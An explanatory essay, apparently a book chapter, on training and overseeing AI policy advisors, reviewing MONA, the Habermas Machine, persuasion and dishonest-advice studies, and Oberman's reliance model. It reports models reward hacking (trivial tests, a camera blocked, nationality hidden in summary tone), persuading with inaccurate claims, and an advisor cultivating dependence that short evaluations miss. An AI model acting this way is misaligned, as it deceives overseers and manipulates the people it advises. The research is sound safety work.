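A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and got a reward if the program passed those tests. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

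A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but stressed that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little money left over. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

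In one experiment, a simulated agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, whereas with MONA it pushed in only one.

The loan summaries are the closest to policy advice. Without lying, an advisor could describe a congestion charge as "a modest daily fee" if it wanted a council to accept the charge, or as "£1,200 a year for a commuter" if it wanted the council to refuse. A list of forbidden statements might not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

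### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned to play it under MONA. Similarly, an overseer who shared the council's doubts about the road closure would not approve it unless the advisor could explain its simulations.

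This loss need not reduce MONA to imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each possible step, a system that optimises perfectly will do at least as well as the expert. They still advise against using MONA for current systems, because people can usually detect and correct reward hacking (getting a high reward in ways the designers do not want) before it does serious harm. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

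Developers who base approval on results to recover the lost performance may bring back the discrimination. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision, and based approval for the loan summary on how well it did. The summaries soon conveyed nationality again, because the frozen model responded to their tone. A prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that it came from discrimination. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues reject a 2025 proposal to cure sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of each answer. They prefer approval given in advance, combined with other ways to help people judge each step.

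The newest measurements come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which analysed data the original team had released for a neural network trained on the box-pushing task. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of cases. This confirms the published difference between the two methods, but it is not an independent replication because Heath did not rerun the full training.

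Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples to estimate how likely each action was to be part of good or cheating behaviour. In the best run, the network again never cheated, but it did the right thing only 11.9% of the time. Most of these trials were single runs with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result does not show that a learned overseer is safe, because a network that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. Longer training might have brought back either the good behaviour or the cheating.

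### When the advice is a single step

MONA was designed to prevent tricks that take several steps, but a recommendation may take only one. If the council's approval in advance is the hurried 9 it gave to Open Streets, MONA will train the advisor to propose Open Streets. MONA will lead the advisor to the plain charge only if the approval comes from somebody who has found the barriers and would give Open Streets a 1. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot cure sycophancy, which takes only one flattering answer, and that it leaves the system with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

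For a single recommendation, the quality of the approver's judgement matters more than the training method. In experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, approval on the spot widened the gap between what people accepted and what they would endorse, because they rewarded errors they could not see. Approval after the results should narrow that gap when people can observe the results for themselves, but it widens the gap when the system can influence what they see. In the MONA experiments, judging each step in advance came closest to what the designers wanted, but the tasks were artificial and none involved advice on a real policy.

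A council that trained its advisor this way would still want its raters to learn from experience. It could teach them with records from other cities, where the advisor had influenced neither the policies nor the traffic counts.

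## What makes people accept an AI's recommendation in experiments?

Training an advisor on people's approval works only if people approve of good policies more often than bad ones. Operators can take reassurance from the acceptance argument only if the same is true. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have built two systems that roughly match the advisor in that argument. Each predicts how people will respond to many possible proposals and puts forward the one with the highest predicted approval.

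### Voting on rules for sharing money

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a game for four players. In each round, the players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how the players share it. If they share it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so each player earns most by contributing nothing, although all four would earn more if everybody contributed everything. In the experiment, one player received ten coins a round, and the other three each received the same number, ten or fewer.

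The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted. A second system tested sharing rules on these imitation players until it found one that won as many of their votes as possible. Real people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, knowing the two rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", and voted for the one they wanted to use in a final paid game.

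| Rival rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Share the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Return each player's own contribution, plus its growth | 60.8% |
| Pay players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their earnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees, who earned £2 per vote | 63.3% |

The players had good reasons for their votes. The AI's rule rewarded poorer players for contributing a large share of what they had, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Compared with the other rules, it combined high total earnings with a fairly equal distribution. But when the starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the rule based on fractions.

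The fourth comparison shows how a poor model of the operators can lead to a bad policy. The system trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority. This rule did not account for the richer player's ability to withhold coins, and that player soon stopped contributing. If the richer player has ten coins and the others have two each, this reduces the largest possible fund from 25.6 coins to 9.6. The poorer players therefore lost too, and the rule did badly even with them.

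A minority without such power would be less safe. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win majority votes might favour the majority at the minority's expense. They present their method as a way to develop policies, and they reject the idea of an AI government.

The players had two advantages that a council usually lacks. They had played under both rules before they voted, and the AI could not describe its rule to them, so it could win votes only through the payments they received.

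### Statements that a group will endorse

The second system works entirely with words. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

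1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it in the same way.

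In 75 groups, the researchers also appointed one member as a human mediator and offered that person a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism.

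Participants' endorsements partly reflected the quality of the statements. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but no fairer as summaries of the opinions. Participants preferred revised statements to first drafts about two-thirds of the time, and a separate test confirmed that the criticisms had improved them. People who disagreed with the majority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revised statements.

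But the machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues point out that it may produce an ill-informed statement if the opinions it receives are ill-informed. If five councillors all wrongly believed that closing a road would cause gridlock, they would probably endorse a well-written statement to that effect. The researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, but without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear.

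Although the developers trained the machine only to win endorsement, people's opinions changed too. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In the citizens' assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused the changes. Opinions also converged in rounds that the human mediator won, so mediation itself may be the cause.

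*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, target and voting method already builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The machine won approval mainly by predicting which statements people would endorse, so its fairness depends on predicting everyone's preferences equally well. They warn that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct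 them. They also expect that, in much larger groups, a system that optimises for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions had invented some of them.

One remedy is to start with small groups. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine could combine the tables' statements in two further rounds, with people able to inspect each one. People must also keep reading and writing as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but it would also replace more of people's actual acceptance with predictions of it.

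### How much can an AI change people's minds?

The Habermas Machine was supposed to represent opinions people already held, but an advisor may try to win support for a policy that people oppose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

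| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

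The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Operators could therefore reduce an advisor's influence by limiting how much it may write, as the low-bandwidth oracle does, but they would also lose useful information, and the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

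People also acted on what the AI told them. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3p compared with an unrelated conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by 6.6p.

### Accurate and inaccurate arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that accurate claims persuade people better than inaccurate ones, an advantage that would give an advisor seeking acceptance a reason to be accurate. Both kinds of claim had about the same association with changes of opinion, and inaccurate ones left people feeling they had learned just as much. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

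An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested ways developers could make a model more persuasive, using 76,977 people and 19 language models. One of the methods closely resembles the advisor in the acceptance argument. The system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, a second model predicted how much each would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction.

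With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other methods had larger effects. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight instructions, but it lowered the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

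The false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and they make more mistakes when they have to produce more. This trade-off between quantity and accuracy may not be permanent, since developers could try to train a model that makes many accurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

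An advisor may not need to know much about each operator to be persuasive. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. Conversation had a larger effect, making two versions of GPT 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message did. A council that wanted to limit an advisor's influence could ask it for a written report and ask someone else its questions.

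### Advice to lie

People accept some advice because it recommends what they already want to do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one paid 50p and reporting a six paid £3, so people could earn more by lying without being caught. Honest reports would average 3.5.

Before rolling, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote some of the pieces, and GPT-J, a language model that the researchers had trained on the human examples, wrote the others. Some participants knew whether a person or the AI had written their advice, while the rest knew only that there was an even chance of each.

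Without advice, reports averaged 3.98, so some people were already lying. AI-written advice to be dishonest raised the average to 4.59, but advice to be honest barely changed it (4.00). Human advice had almost the same effects. Telling participants that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference (4.61). Participants who did not know the source guessed it correctly only half the time.

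*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 1,572 people and an older model, GPT-2. Participants played in pairs and earned money only if both reported the same number. Dishonest AI advice raised the first player's average report from 4.22 to 4.99, while honest AI advice had no effect. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI again did not help.

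Leib and colleagues suggest that people use advice as an excuse. Participants who read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable and more common than those who read honest advice. They also assigned as much responsibility to an AI advisor as to a human one. A council that already wanted to cut a bus service might similarly welcome a recommendation to cut it and ignore one to keep it, so its acceptance would be better evidence of what it wanted than of whether the policy was good.

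These results count against relying on a label that says "written by AI", but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of disclosure. The researchers did not let the human advisors mention that they earned a bonus if readers behaved as advised. Participants were told how the AI had learned to write advice, but careful operators also need to know what an advisor gains from their decision.

### Refusing good advice and accepting bad advice

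People have seemed ready to accept what an AI tells them in the findings described so far, but an older line of research finds a reluctance to rely on algorithms, even when they do better than people. Psychologists associate the term for this, *algorithm aversion*, with a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. The car parts merchants who overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, and lost money as a result, may be an example.

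Whether people accept an AI's recommendation depends partly on the kind of decision. According to research reviewed by Leib and colleagues, people readily use algorithms to estimate numbers, analyse data or give directions, but are reluctant to use them for subjective decisions, especially ethical ones such as parole. A congestion charge involves both kinds of decision, so a council might trust an advisor's traffic forecast but reject its view on whether night workers should pay. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from other people, so they may reject good algorithmic advice for reasons unrelated to algorithms.

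People's stated attitudes toward algorithms are a poor guide to their behavior. Leib and colleagues note that much of the evidence for aversion comes from stated preferences, whereas their participants followed a real AI's advice when it suited them. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements and still endorsed them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Letting a council modify recommendations could help it accept good advice, but an advisor could also use this to win acceptance for a bad policy by leaving the council a minor detail to change.

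The opposite mistake, accepting advice one should refuse, is called *over-reliance*. A measure that reduces one mistake may increase the other. Suppose a council accepts 60% of the good policies an advisor recommends and 30% of the bad ones. The advisor then adds explanations that make every policy sound more convincing, and the council accepts 80% of the good policies and 50% of the bad ones.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
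|---|---|---|
| 70 good, 30 bad | 63 | 71 |
| 30 good, 70 bad | 67 | 59 |

The explanations help if most of the advice is good and do harm if most of it is bad. Either way, the council is no better at telling good policies from bad ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points. To find out whether explanations improve people's judgement, an experiment must include both good and bad recommendations and measure how often people accept each.

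The persuasion experiments suggest that an advisor's arguments may do little to make people accept good recommendations more often than bad ones. An argument for a policy is a kind of explanation, and people responded to accurate and inaccurate claims alike. The experiments by Wen and colleagues also suggest this, because people accepted more of the wrong answers given by models trained on approval.

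AI help in finding faults is more promising. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries of texts. The people could check each criticism against the original text. A council could similarly check a claim that a proposal closes a street by reading the proposal, but it could not check a claim about how an untested policy will affect shops in ten years that way.

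### Would operators do better?

None of these experiments had officials choosing a policy they would have to live with. Most participants were online workers who spent a few minutes on a task with little money at stake. In the 2023 die-rolling experiment, for instance, only one participant in ten received the payment for the roll. Lying in this task does correlate with dodging fares on public transport and missing work without a reason, so it reflects some dishonesty outside the experiment. But a council vote is usually public, and people can hold councillors responsible for it.

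Operators may also have staff, rival experts and weeks to decide. Knowing more about the issue seems to help a little. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The experiments don't show whether experience in argument also helps, because they tested debaters only as persuaders and didn't measure how well they would have resisted the AI.

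Time makes a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A follow-up to the donation experiment, about four and a half months later, found no detectable effect on a new decision to give. A council that voted right after talking to an advisor would be subject to the full effect, so it has reason to wait before making an irreversible decision. Waiting would help less if the councillors kept talking to the advisor, though the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

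Higher stakes could also make people more likely to accept the AI's advice. Councillors would probably think harder about a new road than participants did about a £1 donation, but they would find it harder to check the advice. The players in Koster's game could judge a rule by counting their coins after ten rounds, whereas a council may wait years for a policy's results and may never learn what the alternative would have done.

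## What changes when operators take advice again and again?

The acceptance formula values each message separately, but a council that uses the same advisor for years remembers what happened when it took its advice before. The advice it gets today therefore affects how readily it accepts the next recommendation.

Suppose the council will decide about traffic this year and parking next year. The advisor values its favoured parking policy at 100, and the council would accept that policy 20% of the time if wary and 60% if trusting. If the advisor recommends the congestion charge this year, it scores 36, but drivers' complaints leave the council wary, so its two-year total is 36 + 20 = 56. If it recommends retiming the lights, it scores only 10, but this pleases everyone and leaves the council trusting, so its total is 10 + 60 = 70. The advisor therefore gives the timid advice, although it would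 recommend the charge if the council were not going to ask again.

Wanting to be trusted can also keep an advisor honest, since a council that catches it in one lie may reject all its later advice. But this works only if the council would discover the lie. The advisor benefits from trust even when it hasn't earned it, and flattery may build trust as effectively as good results do.

### A model of growing reliance

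*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models many rounds of advice from an advisor that can only talk. *Reliance*, written ε, is the share of the operators' behaviour that follows the advice. It works like the adherence level in the hospital example, except that the advisor's messages can change it. Oberman's example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later her goals are the same, but she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route herself.

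From one round to the next, reliance changes according to

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message builds new reliance. The factor 1 − ε is included because reliance has less room to grow when people already follow the advisor most of the time. If reliance is 50%, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the new level is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 52.5%. If the advisor kept sending such messages, reliance would settle at η/(η + δ), about 67%.

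The advisor tries to earn as much approval as it can over time. In each round, it can *answer*, giving the most helpful response it can without building dependence, or *cultivate*, giving an engaging but slightly less useful response that builds dependence. A traffic advisor might cultivate by praising the council's judgement and leaving out the calculations that would let engineers check its work. Cultivating immediately lowers approval by c. But approval also includes a bonus of α × ε, where ε is the operators' reliance on the advisor and α is how fast approval rises with that reliance, because people who already defer to the advisor question its answers less and rate them higher.

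The last quantity is the discount factor γ, which is how much approval in the next round is worth to the advisor compared with approval now. At γ = 0.95, approval 14 rounds away counts for about half as much as approval now.

Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message raises the next round's approval by αη. A fraction 1 − δ of that gain survives into each later round, and the advisor discounts it by γ every time. The total gain is therefore

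γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ)),

which is greater than the cost c exactly when γ is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Oberman proves that an advisor at or below this patience threshold does best by always answering. In his example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 is above the threshold, and in a relationship with no end it would give up 0.1 now for 0.19 later.

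If 5% of the operators' reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the same advisor would have no reason to cultivate. Regular practice at making decisions without the advisor might make their reliance fade like this.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Now suppose the relationship starts afresh after a fixed number of rounds. In a 15-round session, a first-round message that cultivates reliance gains the advisor about 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, less than the 0.1 the advisor loses by sending it. In a 16-round session, the gain rises to about 0.102. The best advisor in Oberman's example therefore cultivates reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

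At 16 rounds, the harm is still tiny, because the advisor cultivates only once. His formulas give these results for longer sessions:

| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Reliance they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The advisor cultivates at the beginning, when it has the most time to benefit, and stops once the remaining gain is too small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit, it would stop only when reliance reached about 90%. Evaluators who tested this advisor in short sessions would see only helpful answers, even if it knew how long each session would last and did not intend to deceive them.

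### Checks, caps and resets

Operators cannot prevent growing reliance by checking, before they adopt an advisor, that no message can shift their behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message will pass, because advice can affect only the share of behaviour that follows it. The limit rises with reliance, so messages will keep passing as the advisor takes over more decisions. A message that builds reliance can even recommend exactly what the council was about to do, so an inspector looking for advice that changed a decision would miss it.

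Oberman proves that operators cannot fix this with a stricter check of the same kind. A patient enough advisor can eventually leave them with almost no power to secure what they want, however little they rely on it at the start. To limit the loss, they would also have to know how long the relationship will last and how much the advisor values the future.

A *cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. For instance, the council could have its engineers settle 99 of every 100 traffic schemes without the advisor. A cap limits how much control the council can lose from then on. If the best decision in each round is worth 1, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. The council can lose at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², which is 4 for a cap of 1%. For a cap of 5%, this limit is 20, the value of the whole future, so the general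 guarantee is useless, though the loss in a particular case may be much smaller. The advisor still has a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

A *reset* wipes the advisor's memory at regular intervals and, in the model, returns reliance to a starting level. If the intervals are short enough, as with the 15-round sessions, the advisor never gains more from cultivation than it gives up. But the councillors keep their memories, and those who already trust the advisor start each new session with high reliance. A reset also doesn't limit how much rapport an advisor can build within a session.

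Neither measure undoes what the advisor has already caused. Suppose the city has a tramline that it could not afford to rebuild, and every month the advisor recommends tearing it up. With reliance capped at 5%, the line has a 95% chance of surviving each month, but only about an 8% chance of surviving 50 months. Resets have the same weakness if reliance grows again between them. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset advisor forgets everything and must learn about the city again.

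### What the model leaves out

In Oberman's model, operators either do as the advisor says or do what they would have done anyway. Oberman deliberately leaves out operators who use the advice to make a plan of their own, although for many this would be the best use of an advisor. For example, a driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road, and a council might read the advisor's simulations and design a better scheme than the one it proposed.

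Reliance in the model also depends on how much the advisor encourages it, regardless of how good the advice is. Real operators would sometimes notice bad results and stop listening. On the other hand, the model assumes that operators never get worse at deciding alone. Engineers who have not planned a junction for ten years may have forgotten how, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore their skill.

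Oberman chose his numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from real users, so nobody should treat 15 rounds as a safe limit for an actual system. The operators' goals also stay fixed throughout, though years of advice could easily change what a council wants.

### Judging advice that changes what people want

Suppose a council would rate a car ban at −100 today, but at +100 after two years of hearing about quiet streets from its advisor. Whether the advisor has served the council well depends on which rating counts.

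*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a similar example. Bob does not want a recommendation system showing him conspiracy theories, and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive breaks even on the second item and gains from the third onwards, so if it plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him.

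Judging everything by what people wanted at the start can lock in bad preferences, even though it may seem safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there however miserable he became. Similarly, a system that learned Bob's preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist would keep him one.

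They compare eight standards and find a fault in each.

| Preferences used to judge the AI | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those people have at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Objections they had before they changed do not count |
| Those they had at the start | The AI may prevent them from changing their minds |
| Those they would have developed without the AI | It cannot help them develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
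| Those they have at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those they have now, ignoring all later effects | Influence that pays off at once is still worthwhile |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set they could come to have | The AI may act only if all of them favour the result over having no AI, which may rule out everything |

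The last standard is the most cautious. It would let an advisor change the council's mind about cars only if the council would be glad of the advisor's work both before and after. Under this standard, the system could do nothing for Bob, because his two selves disagree completely.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. A council that moves from −100 to +100 may have been swayed by two years of propaganda, or it may have tried a car-free Sunday and enjoyed it. To tell these apart, somebody has to look at how the change happened and decide which ways of changing a person's mind are legitimate.

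Their work also complicates the case for resets. A system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it loses when they are disappointed, while a system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait. Short sessions remove an advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance, but they may also remove its incentive to protect a good reputation.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. But a popular AI advisor could slowly change the minds of thousands of councils at once, whereas a friend would change only one person's.

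### Deference in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people hand their judgement over to an AI. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, from one week of December 2025, by whether the conversation might give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

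Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). When the researchers included moderate cases of any kind, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for those about society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. A few later said things like "it wasn't me" and told Claude that they regretted sending its messages.

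User ratings offer some support for Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. But ratings were well below average when people showed regret about something they had done on Claude's advice. People seem to rate an advisor lower for harm they recognise, which limits how much approval it can gain by cultivating reliance.

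Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. New versions of Claude may have contributed, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

The study did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it cannot show whether reliance grows in the way Oberman describes. Testing that would require records of the same operators over months, including decisions they made without the advisor.

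Sharma and colleagues also do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but can still get where they want to go. Oberman's standard is stricter. He counts operators' reliance on an advisor as a loss of control even if it always recommends what they would have chosen, because they could not resist if it began to recommend something else. The looser standard may satisfy a council that wants good roads while the advisor behaves well, but the stricter one matters if the advisor's behaviour might change, for example after its developer updates it.

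### When whole institutions come to rely on AI

Reliance can also grow when the advisor doesn't try to encourage it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government through many small, sensible decisions to let AI do more.

They argue that these institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do most of the work, institutions need people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

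Competition then pushes companies to follow AI recommendations without checking them, because a company whose managers check every one will be slower than its rivals and may go out of business. Governments could protect the human role by law, but companies that profit from AI would have more money to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its designers intended, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

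The cap only works if something outside the relationship enforces it, and Oberman admits that the people who would do so also use AI. A council might set a limit of 1% and then raise it every year because neighbouring cities that follow their advisors more closely are building roads faster. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats such drift and the deliberate efforts of a single AI as two independent routes to the same result, in which people keep formal authority that no longer has any force.

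Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people usually interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise against it. He expects protests, conflict and large differences between countries, any of which could slow or reverse the trend.

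Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that each institution people might use to resist would be under pressure from the others. The two sides disagree about whether the resistance or the pressure would be stronger, and neither measures it. Jedlička is right that any forecast should include opposition, but he does not show that it would come early enough, and the conflict he expects could itself do great harm. His objection is strongest where people can feel a policy's effects directly. Drivers shut out of a city will protest no matter what the advisor has told the council, but they are less likely to protest about charges that only the advisor can adjust.

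*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats delegating tasks to AI as a threat to humanity's future only if people permanently lose the means to take those tasks back. A council that still employs engineers and keeps its own traffic data can stop using its advisor next month. If it dismissed the engineers ten years ago and only the advisor can read the data, the council can still vote to stop, but it may then be unable to run the city's traffic.
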